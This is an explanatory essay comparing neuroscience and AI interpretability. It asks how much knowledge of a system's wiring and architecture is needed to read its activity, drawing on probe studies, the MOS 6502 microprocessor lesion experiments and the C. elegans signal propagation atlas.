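# Does reading a neural system's internal activity require knowing its structure in advance?

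## What can be known about a system before its activity is read

A brain and an artificial neural network both consist of many simple units that influence one another through connections. The system's activity is how fast each neuron is firing or, in an artificial network, the number each unit holds at a given moment (AI researchers mostly say "activations"). Neuroscientists and AI researchers record this activity for much the same reason, to find out what a system is perceiving, preparing or computing.

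AI researchers can start out knowing far more about a system's structure than neuroscientists usually do. They can look up every weight in a network, the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives the next. They can also record every unit's response to millions of inputs without any lab work. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists this advantage first. Outsiders cannot do this with many of the leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. A neuroscientist usually records a small fraction of the neurons and knows almost none of the wiring between them. Complete connectomes, maps of which neurons form synapses with which, exist only for small animals. One of the newest covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to WebWire's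 *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The human samples mapped so far are about a cubic millimetre, which Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, put at one-millionth of a brain.

Yet both groups read internal states, and neuroscientists did so for decades while knowing hardly any of the wiring. How much a person must know about a system's structure before they can make sense of its activity probably depends on what they want to do with that activity.

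### Reading, changing and explaining

Reading a state means inferring from recorded activity something about what the system is perceiving, doing or processing. Researchers can easily score a method by fitting it to some recordings and counting how often it is right on others not used for fitting.

Changing a state means altering the system's activity to produce a change in behaviour that the researcher chose beforehand. The intervention succeeds if it produces that change and leaves the rest of the behaviour intact. An intervention that leaves a language model producing gibberish would not count as control, even though it changes the model's behaviour.

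Explaining a system means describing how it computes its activity and behaviour. Philosophers of science largely agree on what such an explanation contains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that it identifies a set of parts and their activities, organised so as to produce the phenomenon, and that a good explanation shows where to intervene. They doubt that any network has one correct division into parts, since a division that helps control outputs may be of little use for detecting deception.

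There is less agreement on what counts as a successful explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. One of the stricter tests they describe is to build a replacement by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did with simple parts for the section of an image network that detects curves. Jain and Lichtman propose similar benchmarks for brain circuits, including simulating a circuit's activity and predicting the effects of silencing particular neurons or cutting particular connections. But prediction alone seems too weak a standard, because a simulation with millions of fitted numbers could pass both of these tests without helping anyone understand how the circuit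 works. An explanation should also identify the parts and say what each contributes.

### Kinds of prior knowledge

At the coarsest level, one can know a system's architecture, the general plan that exists before any learning. According to Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, programmers typically set in advance an artificial network's number of layers, the number of units in each, which units connect to which, the function each unit applies to its input, and the learning procedure, including the score that training is meant to improve. The rougher counterpart in a brain consists of regions, layers, cell types and the connections that can form between them.

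Knowledge of the connections themselves is much more detailed. It can be complete, as with a microprocessor in which researchers have traced every transistor. For brains, it leaves out information that is available for artificial networks. *Visualizing Weights* likens a connectome to knowing only which weights are not zero, without knowing whether each connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. This slightly understates what connectomes show, because they usually include synapse counts, which give some hint of strength. But wiring also leaves out most unit properties, meaning how quickly each element responds to its inputs, above what threshold, and with what effect on its neighbours, all of which a line of code specifies for an artificial unit. Jain and Lichtman, who make connectomes themselves, concede that purely anatomical maps largely miss the transmitters and receptors, the ion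 channels that shape a neuron's excitability, and substances such as dopamine that can reconfigure a whole circuit without visibly changing its structure.

A researcher may also know what task the system performs. A language model's main training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Ku and colleagues recount how McCoy and colleagues reasoned from this task alone, without looking inside a model, that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where commonness should make no difference. For example, when GPT-4 was asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The tasks of brain regions are harder to identify. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) write in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that researchers often do not know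 what the task is in vision.

Researchers may also have two kinds of knowledge that don't concern how the system is built. One is labelled data, which are recordings paired with what the system was perceiving, doing or processing at the time. The other is statistical knowledge of whatever the activity represents. For example, someone who reconstructs a picture from activity in visual cortex may know a great deal about pictures even if they know little about cortex. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe methods that allow only outputs with the statistics of natural images, or even only actual photographs. These restrictions make the reconstructions look better, but they also make it harder to tell how much of the picture came from the brain.

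### Architecture and learned structure

Knowing a system's architecture is different from knowing its learned structure, the organisation that training or experience produces inside the architecture. The designers of a language model know its architecture completely because they wrote it, but they do not know its learned structure. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and wrap around, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

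Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error. Researchers could explain it once they looked inside the model and found units that respond to both images and text, though nothing in its architecture specifies such units.

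Having a network's weights is not enough to understand how it works. *Visualizing Weights* compares them to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which determine everything the program does but are very hard to follow. Architecture also provides some information, because it narrows the solutions that training is likely to find. Whittington and Dorrell cite work in which different architectures learned different solutions to sequence-memory tasks. Recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back on one another) learned a solution resembling activity in prefrontal cortex, while recurrent networks with an added external memory learned one resembling activity in the hippocampal formation.

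In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. At the computational level a cash register does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the total. Its algorithm is its procedure for adding, and its implementation is the cogs or circuits that carry out the procedure. Someone who has all the weights of a language model knows its implementation and its training task, but not its algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly treats it as trivial to call the network's whole calculation from input to output "the algorithm". For brains, Whittington and Dorrell think that the task, the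 fact of being a neural network and a few biological details (firing rates cannot be negative, and activity uses energy) narrow down the algorithm surprisingly far, though they describe this thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

### A linear decoder, worked through

Most reading of internal states relies on a decoder, a function that a researcher fits to turn recorded activity into something known, such as a word or a movement. AI researchers call a simple decoder a probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) equates linear probes with multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established technique in brain imaging. A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. These weights are part of the decoder and are separate from the weights of the connections between units.

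Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone records three units while an animal looks at a picture of a cat or a dog.

| Viewing | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | cat (1) |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | cat (1) |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | dog (0) |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | dog (0) |

No single unit separates the animals. Unit 1, for instance, is at 7 and 9 for cats and at 8 and 2 for dogs. But with cats coded as 1 and dogs as 0, exactly one set of weights reproduces all four labels:

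score = 0.25 × unit 1 − 0.25 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3 − 0.25

The animal sees a new picture, and the units' activity levels are 8, 6 and 4. The score is 2 − 1.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is below the halfway threshold of 0.5, so the decoder predicts "dog".

The fit used only twelve activity readings and four labels. The same readings would give the same weights whether unit 1 excites unit 2, inhibits it, or has no connection to it. Nor is the minus sign in front of unit 2 evidence of inhibition. In the invented data, unit 2 carries no information about the picture, only a fluctuation that also disturbs unit 1, so subtracting unit 2 reduces the noise in unit 1's reading. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a similar two-channel example to warn against treating decoder weights as a map of where the information is.

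The perfect fit proves very little so far, because three weights and a constant could have matched any four labels attached to these readings. The decoder therefore has to be tested on new recordings. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that if these come from the same two photographs, a decoder should succeed even on the retina, where the patterns for cats in general and dogs in general are thoroughly tangled. Testing whether the activity distinguishes the categories requires recordings made with other cats and other dogs. Probes of language models can similarly score well by memorising individual words. To measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising, researchers run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), that give each word type a random label.

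### Decodable and used

When a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron that received the same signals could in principle extract the same information, but the decoder's success does not show that any neuron does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its discussion of probes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) compares what can be decoded from areas of cortex with the effects of silencing them. Mice turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast of two striped patterns to the centre of a screen, or held still if no pattern appeared. Just before a mouse moved, the researchers could decode the upcoming movement from activity across most of the imaged cortex, and the signal was strongest in the primary motor and somatosensory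 areas. They then silenced 52 sites one at a time, using a laser to activate light-sensitive inhibitory neurons. Silencing the areas with the strongest movement signals had only minor effects on whether the mice moved. The patterns could be decoded from visual cortex and a frontal area, and silencing these areas biased choices away from the side opposite the silenced site, by 35% for visual cortex and 22% for the frontal area.

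Language models show the same split. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials the model had answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyses a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Deleting items that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs, while deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. Random deletions flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone could not have shown which items mattered to the model's behaviour.

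So evidence of use has to come from interventions, and these can mislead in both directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a song region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing at once because the sudden loss also upsets circuits downstream, yet birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. An intervention can also have no effect even when the system normally uses the silenced part. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* concerns a brain area where the rest of the system makes up for the loss, and later parts of a language model can partly do the same after someone deletes one of its components. Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge that silencing a region may do nothing because another region carries the same signal.

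A second intervention can sometimes show whether a system uses a part that seemed dispensable. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues (2016) of a frontal area in mice whose activity, in both hemispheres, predicts an upcoming movement. After Li's team briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had, but after they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse was due to move. Either hemisphere can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so silencing only one side could have wrongly suggested that the mouse does not need the area.

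## A microprocessor whose every connection is known

Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mammal's brain, so neuroscientists cannot check how much one would explain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the field's standard methods on a system engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. They wanted to avoid a problem Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, which is that neuroscientists need the right data to test their analysis methods but need tested methods to tell whether the data will be useful.

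### The wiring map and the explanation to aim for

A team called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip. They dissolved its packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a light microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the layers partly with software and partly by hand. Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) quotes the team's account: they outlined about 20,000 components as polygons and worked out the circuits from where the polygons touch. The finished map contains 3,510 transistors, which are switches with three terminals, and shows what each terminal connects to. The photographs missed one layer of the chip, so the team inferred another 1,018 transistors from the circuits around them. These transistors only hold wires at a high voltage by default.

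Every transistor in this map follows the same known rule, so the properties of every unit were known, which is not the case for a brain's connectome. The map and the rule were enough to build a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire at every moment and runs the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded only the games starting up.

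Most computer science students learn what an explanation of a processor looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch particular parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these signals make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. A later instruction may copy the result to memory. Each part is made of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains a byte-wide adder, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of their analyses would lead towards this description.

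### Patterns in the wiring and the activity

The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm grouped transistors by their connections and found several "types" in the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. One type stored data between clock ticks, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and nobody could learn from the groups that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

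Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. They then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, as a neuroscientist might for a neuron in visual cortex. A few transistors spiked much more at particular brightness levels, yet none of the five that the paper shows is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that spike rate and brightness were related only because both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

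Jonas and Kording found that most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet assuming that transistors act independently gave badly wrong predictions of how many in a group of 64 would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings of neurons and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. Averaging activity over small regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner does, also gave results familiar from neuroscience, including rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about it.

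Jonas and Kording then looked for influences between regions using Granger causality, which counts region A as influencing region B if A's past activity improves predictions of B beyond what B's own past allows. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the status bits. Other results were wrong. In Donkey Kong the two parts of the decoder seemed to communicate, although they work independently, and in Pitfall the accumulator seemed not to influence the registers, although it does. No one could have told which results were right without already knowing the chip.

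The same method, Granger causality, can fail on neurons. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss work by Kispersky and colleagues on a small, well-mapped circuit that controls how a crab filters its food. The method found a significant connection between two cells that are not directly connected. In a computer model of the circuit, the method worked when the cells fired irregularly but failed when they fired in their natural rhythm.

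In the last of these analyses, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six components, each a pattern that rises and falls over time. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that sets whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. So the activity did reveal something about the chip's state. But recognising what the components meant required prior knowledge of the signals, and the components did not show what the chip was doing with its memory.

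### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Interventions should be more informative than correlations, but they can still mislead. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 others each stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) If losing a neuron abolished one behaviour and spared two others, a neuroscientist might conclude that the neuron was specialised for that behaviour. The same reasoning would classify some of the chip's transistors as specialised for Donkey Kong.

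No transistor in the microprocessor can have been designed for Donkey Kong, because the chip's designers finished their work years before the game came out in 1981. Each transistor belongs to some general-purpose part, such as an adder, and the games differ in which parts they use. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame. Disabling a transistor that the chip needs only for that instruction will then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running. The lesion correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs this transistor to start, but any other game that used the instruction would need it too. Jonas and Kording think that their game-specific results are unlikely to hold for other games.

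Concluding that the chip doesn't need the 1,565 transistors without an effect would be a similar mistake. The test covered only start-up and one kind of damage, so these include any transistor that the chip needs only later in a game or that causes trouble only when stuck off.

In mice, silencing experiments separated the areas that a choice depends on from areas that only carry a signal about it. The chip shows that we can know a part is necessary without knowing what it does. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers that no longer display a picture properly have a damaged video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

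### What the map made possible

These methods did not produce an explanation, even with complete structure and complete recordings. Still, Jonas and Kording say that they could not have done the study without the wiring map, because the simulation depends on it. A person who doesn't know what a register is can use the simulation to predict exactly what the chip will do and compute the effect of damaging any transistor. They can also search for a change that produces a chosen effect by trying changes one after another.

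Engineers also learned how parts of the chip work from the same map. Steil's *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU* presented new insights into, for example, the chip's "illegal" opcodes, which are instruction codes that it carries out although its makers never documented them. Engineers have a big advantage because they know what processors contain and can look for it. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip has them. Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that what their study lacked was a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. The engineers' success fits this view, but Seol offers no new experiment to test it. Jonas and Kording think that better-controlled experiments and better analysis methods would also have helped.

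### Objections to the comparison

Jonas and Kording agree that a chip is not much like a brain. Neurons are analogue and noisy, and they typically have hundreds or thousands of times more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences, such as the chip's single type of unit, lack of randomness and small size, should make the chip easier to understand. They see little reason to think their methods would give more meaningful results on brains.

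That may be too pessimistic about lesions. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly all the neurons of larval zebrafish and destroyed small groups of them with a laser. The effects on swimming varied widely, and the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. Graded effects like these contain more information than whether a game starts. Benster still doubts that lesions across a whole brain would reveal how it works.

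The games are also badly controlled experiments, because starting one uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running. They argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that requires only one kind of computation. This justifies the comparison with neuroscience as people practise it, but does not show how well the methods would work in better experiments.

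Benster suggests setting the voltages on a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with a whole adder. Together with the wiring map, this might produce the description engineers want. The method would probably work on a chip, where the modules have clear boundaries, but nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules.

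Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes the complaint that Jonas and Kording attacked a straw man. They do say they tested the "naïve use" of these methods, and they draw the fairly narrow conclusion that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the magazine that most thoughtful people already believed something like this without saying so.

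### AI methods on systems with known answers

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are known before trusting them on brains. AI researchers have a similar problem with transformers, the networks behind most language models. They often look for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so it uses networks whose circuits researchers built in.

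To make a transformer with a known circuit, someone writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr converts it into weights. Compiled weights look different from trained ones, so for a collection called InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to keep each program's circuit while having more natural weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts 86 programs in InterpBench and 121 in TracrBench, whose programs GPT-4 wrote.

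In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits. The agents knew which parts belonged to each circuit and saw example inputs and outputs. They had to work out what each part did by testing hypotheses with interventions. The best agent put 79% of the parts in the correct category out of five, and another correctly described the task of 83% of the circuits. Newer models would probably do better.

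But an agent can describe the task correctly without explaining the network. On a subset of 31 circuits, Khan and colleagues also ran a general coding agent without their step-by-step procedure. It described the task correctly as often as the agents that used the procedure, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four, it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples. The agents also analyzed a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described 8 of the circuit's 10 parts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it, a mistake that is also easy to make with the brightness-tuned transistors.

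Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a learned dictionary, have done badly on some of these tests. Researchers generate artificial activations from a list of known features and check whether the dictionary recovers those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. So they described the activity fairly well using mostly the wrong features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which should have made them easier to find than real ones.

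In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated larger and more realistic data, with features that correlate and overlap. One type of autoencoder reconstructed these activations better by exploiting noise from the overlap, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on features known to exist is unlikely to work on a real language model.

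The most encouraging results come from doing the reverse of compiling, which is extracting a program from a trained network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They first translate a network into an equivalent program, which can be enormous. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. They then delete whatever has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace learned operations with simple ones, such as "look at the previous position". This reduces the character-counting program to three lines, which count how often each character appears and pick the most common one.

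Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the extracted program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, and on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets) where a network could do so. They failed on all six tasks and languages where the networks could not handle longer inputs.

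Like Jonas and Kording, Huang and colleagues had the complete structure and could record and change anything. But they also had a good idea of what form the explanation would take. Theorists had conjectured that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task, so they could search the networks for short RASP programs. Having every weight did not help with networks that probably contained no such program.

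### Back to the chip

Jonas and Kording judged for themselves whether an analysis had brought them closer to understanding the chip. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) sought a numerical test in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with agreed explanations, including the 6502, a transformer compiled with Tracr and a simulated gas. For each, they also created mismatches by altering the explanation or the system. They then checked which of more than thirty measures distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

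Comparing outputs is not enough to detect a bad explanation. One of the bad explanations, of a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, has the carry between the two columns backwards, but a later step reverses the error, so every sum comes out right. For example, 1 + 1 is 01 + 01 in binary. In the real circuit, the first column gives 0 and carries 1, so the result is 10, or 2. In the bad explanation, the carry is 0, but the second column treats it as a 1, so the result is also 2. Forcing the carry to 0 in both reveals the difference, because the circuit then gives 0 while the explanation still predicts 2.

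Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error, averages such mismatches over many interventions:

error = average distance between the explanation's prediction and the system's actual response, translated into the explanation's terms

The measure also includes disturbing the parts that an explanation leaves out, because leaving a part out implies that it doesn't matter. Only measures that used interventions were reliable, and only those that also disturbed the omitted parts caught all six subtle errors that the team had designed as a further test. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but detecting that an explanation is wrong for one input in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand interventions.

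For the 6502, they compared simulations of the chip at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. They made the bad versions by fixing one bit of the accumulator at 0, and their measure distinguished these from the intact chip. This is much easier than the problem Jonas and Kording set. The variables at all three levels are the contents of the registers and the status flags, so the test does not cover what any individual transistor does. The chip's explanations also left out no parts, so the extra check had nothing to disturb. Finally, the measure can only be used on an explanation that someone has already found, and here people had extracted the gate-level description from the chip by hand.

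## A worm whose wiring diagram does not predict how signals travel

Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. Unlike the people who simulated the 6502 chip, they know fairly little about how each neuron responds to its inputs.

An adult hermaphrodite *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers can find the same ones in every animal, so each has a name. AVAL and AVAR, for example, are a left and right pair that help the worm move backwards. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, count 279 neurons in the main network, 20 in the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ) and 3 that form no synapses. The main network has 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter onto another, and 890 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between two neurons.

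The 1986 map, which White and colleagues assembled from electron microscope images, had a major gap among the motor neurons along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents a nearly complete version. The newer map still combines partial images of three worms, one of them a male, and probably lacks many gap junctions, which are hard to see.

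Many people hailed the first map of the worm's wiring as a blueprint for the flow of signals, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a colour code that identifies individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. The team found no correlation between such recordings and the connectome. This was controversial, but an independent team got the same result a year later. Both studies were limited to neurons that happened to be active, however, and two neurons can be active together merely because a third drives both, so researchers had to trigger signals themselves to find out how they travel.

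### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in 113 worms. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off. Every neuron also carried Yemini's colour code and a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does in an active neuron. The worms were awake but could hardly move. Every 30 seconds a laser shone on one neuron, usually a random one, for half a second or less, while a microscope recorded activity in the rest of the head.

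The team tested 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a possible responder, 66% of all such pairs in the head. They called a pair functionally connected if the responder's activity after stimulation differed reliably from its activity in recordings without stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the connections they accepted would be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, met it.

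The other 94% are not necessarily unconnected. Randi and colleagues used a separate test to identify pairs they could confidently call non-connected, and many pairs passed neither test. A functional connection is also not the same as a synapse, because the signal may have passed through several other neurons.

### From the connectome to a prediction

To compare the wiring diagram with the measured responses, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, because the number of synapses between two neurons describes only their direct connection. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, averaged over the connectomes of four worms. They determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory from an analysis of which transmitter and receptor genes each neuron expresses, and assumed it was excitatory if the genes were ambiguous. For other properties, such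 as how quickly a neuron responds, they used values common in worm models. They then injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and recorded the peak response of every other neuron.

They scored the agreement between predicted and measured responses with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average response)

R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The connectome's predictions scored below zero, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. A negative score is possible because the team adjusted the predictions only by a single scale factor, which converts simulated voltage into brightness. Some pairs with almost no predicted response responded strongly.

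One possible reason is that the strengths and signs were wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, allowing only the connections in the wiring diagram, and agreement improved but was still poor.

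Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation could also have failed because of its other assumptions. But some of the mismatch is visible without any simulation, because a large fraction of the neuron pairs with a direct synapse or gap junction passed the test for being functionally non-connected.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neurons can also release neuropeptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. A connectome does not show these routes. To test whether they mattered, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These mutants have working ordinary synapses but lack a protein that neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles, which hold neuropeptides and substances such as dopamine and serotonin.

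The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections than normal worms, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring, though still poorly. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes.

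Randi and colleagues then found 53 other pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but non-connected in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for communicating entirely outside synapses. Signals between them were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second. This was surprising because neuroscientists had mostly thought that the substances that carry these signals slowly change how excitable neurons are, rather than pass on a signal much as a synapse does.

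The potential for this kind of signalling is large. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene activity to work out which neurons can release monoamines, the group that includes dopamine and serotonin, and which have receptors for them. Only 80 of the 1,940 possible links coincided with a synapse or gap junction. For instance, two neurons release the monoamine tyramine and 114 have receptors for it, but only 7 of those 114 receive a synapse from a neuron that releases it. These links are only potential, because a neuron can have a receptor without enough of the monoamine ever reaching it.

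### What the wiring did predict

The wiring did have some predictive value. Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs with only indirect routes, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route got longer. The simulation was worse at predicting the exact sizes of responses than at making coarse distinctions, but the pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly than the rest.

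Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons are active together without stimulation, using recordings from other worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the simulation did a little better. The best predictions came from a second simulation, which needs no wiring diagram. They built it from the measured responses by fitting a curve to how each responding neuron's activity follows that of each stimulated neuron.

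The atlas also has limitations. The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones even before they were immobilised, crawling at 0.02 mm per second instead of 0.15. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign. An average over many worms may therefore miss connections that work only in certain states, such as hunger.

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) found that the worm's wiring and signalling maps mostly differ in their overall organisation. The Transmitter reports that groups of neurons with dense wiring among themselves did not match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in moving backwards, were among the best-connected in both maps. Researchers commonly look for hubs and modules in a connectome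 and infer what they do, but in the worm this would often have pointed them to the wrong neurons.

### One small circuit with many possible settings

Even if the worm's connectome included every chemical route, it would still lack the unit properties, and a much smaller circuit shows how much these matter. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters, produces a steady pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Neuroscientists know its wiring well. A group of pacemaker neurons fires in bursts and inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP fires, then PY, and the cycle repeats.

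Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with three neurons, the pacemakers being merged into one, and seven synapses. They kept the wiring plan and varied everything else. The four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP could each have one of five strengths, including zero, and the three onto PY one of six. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. They then simulated every combination:

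5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits

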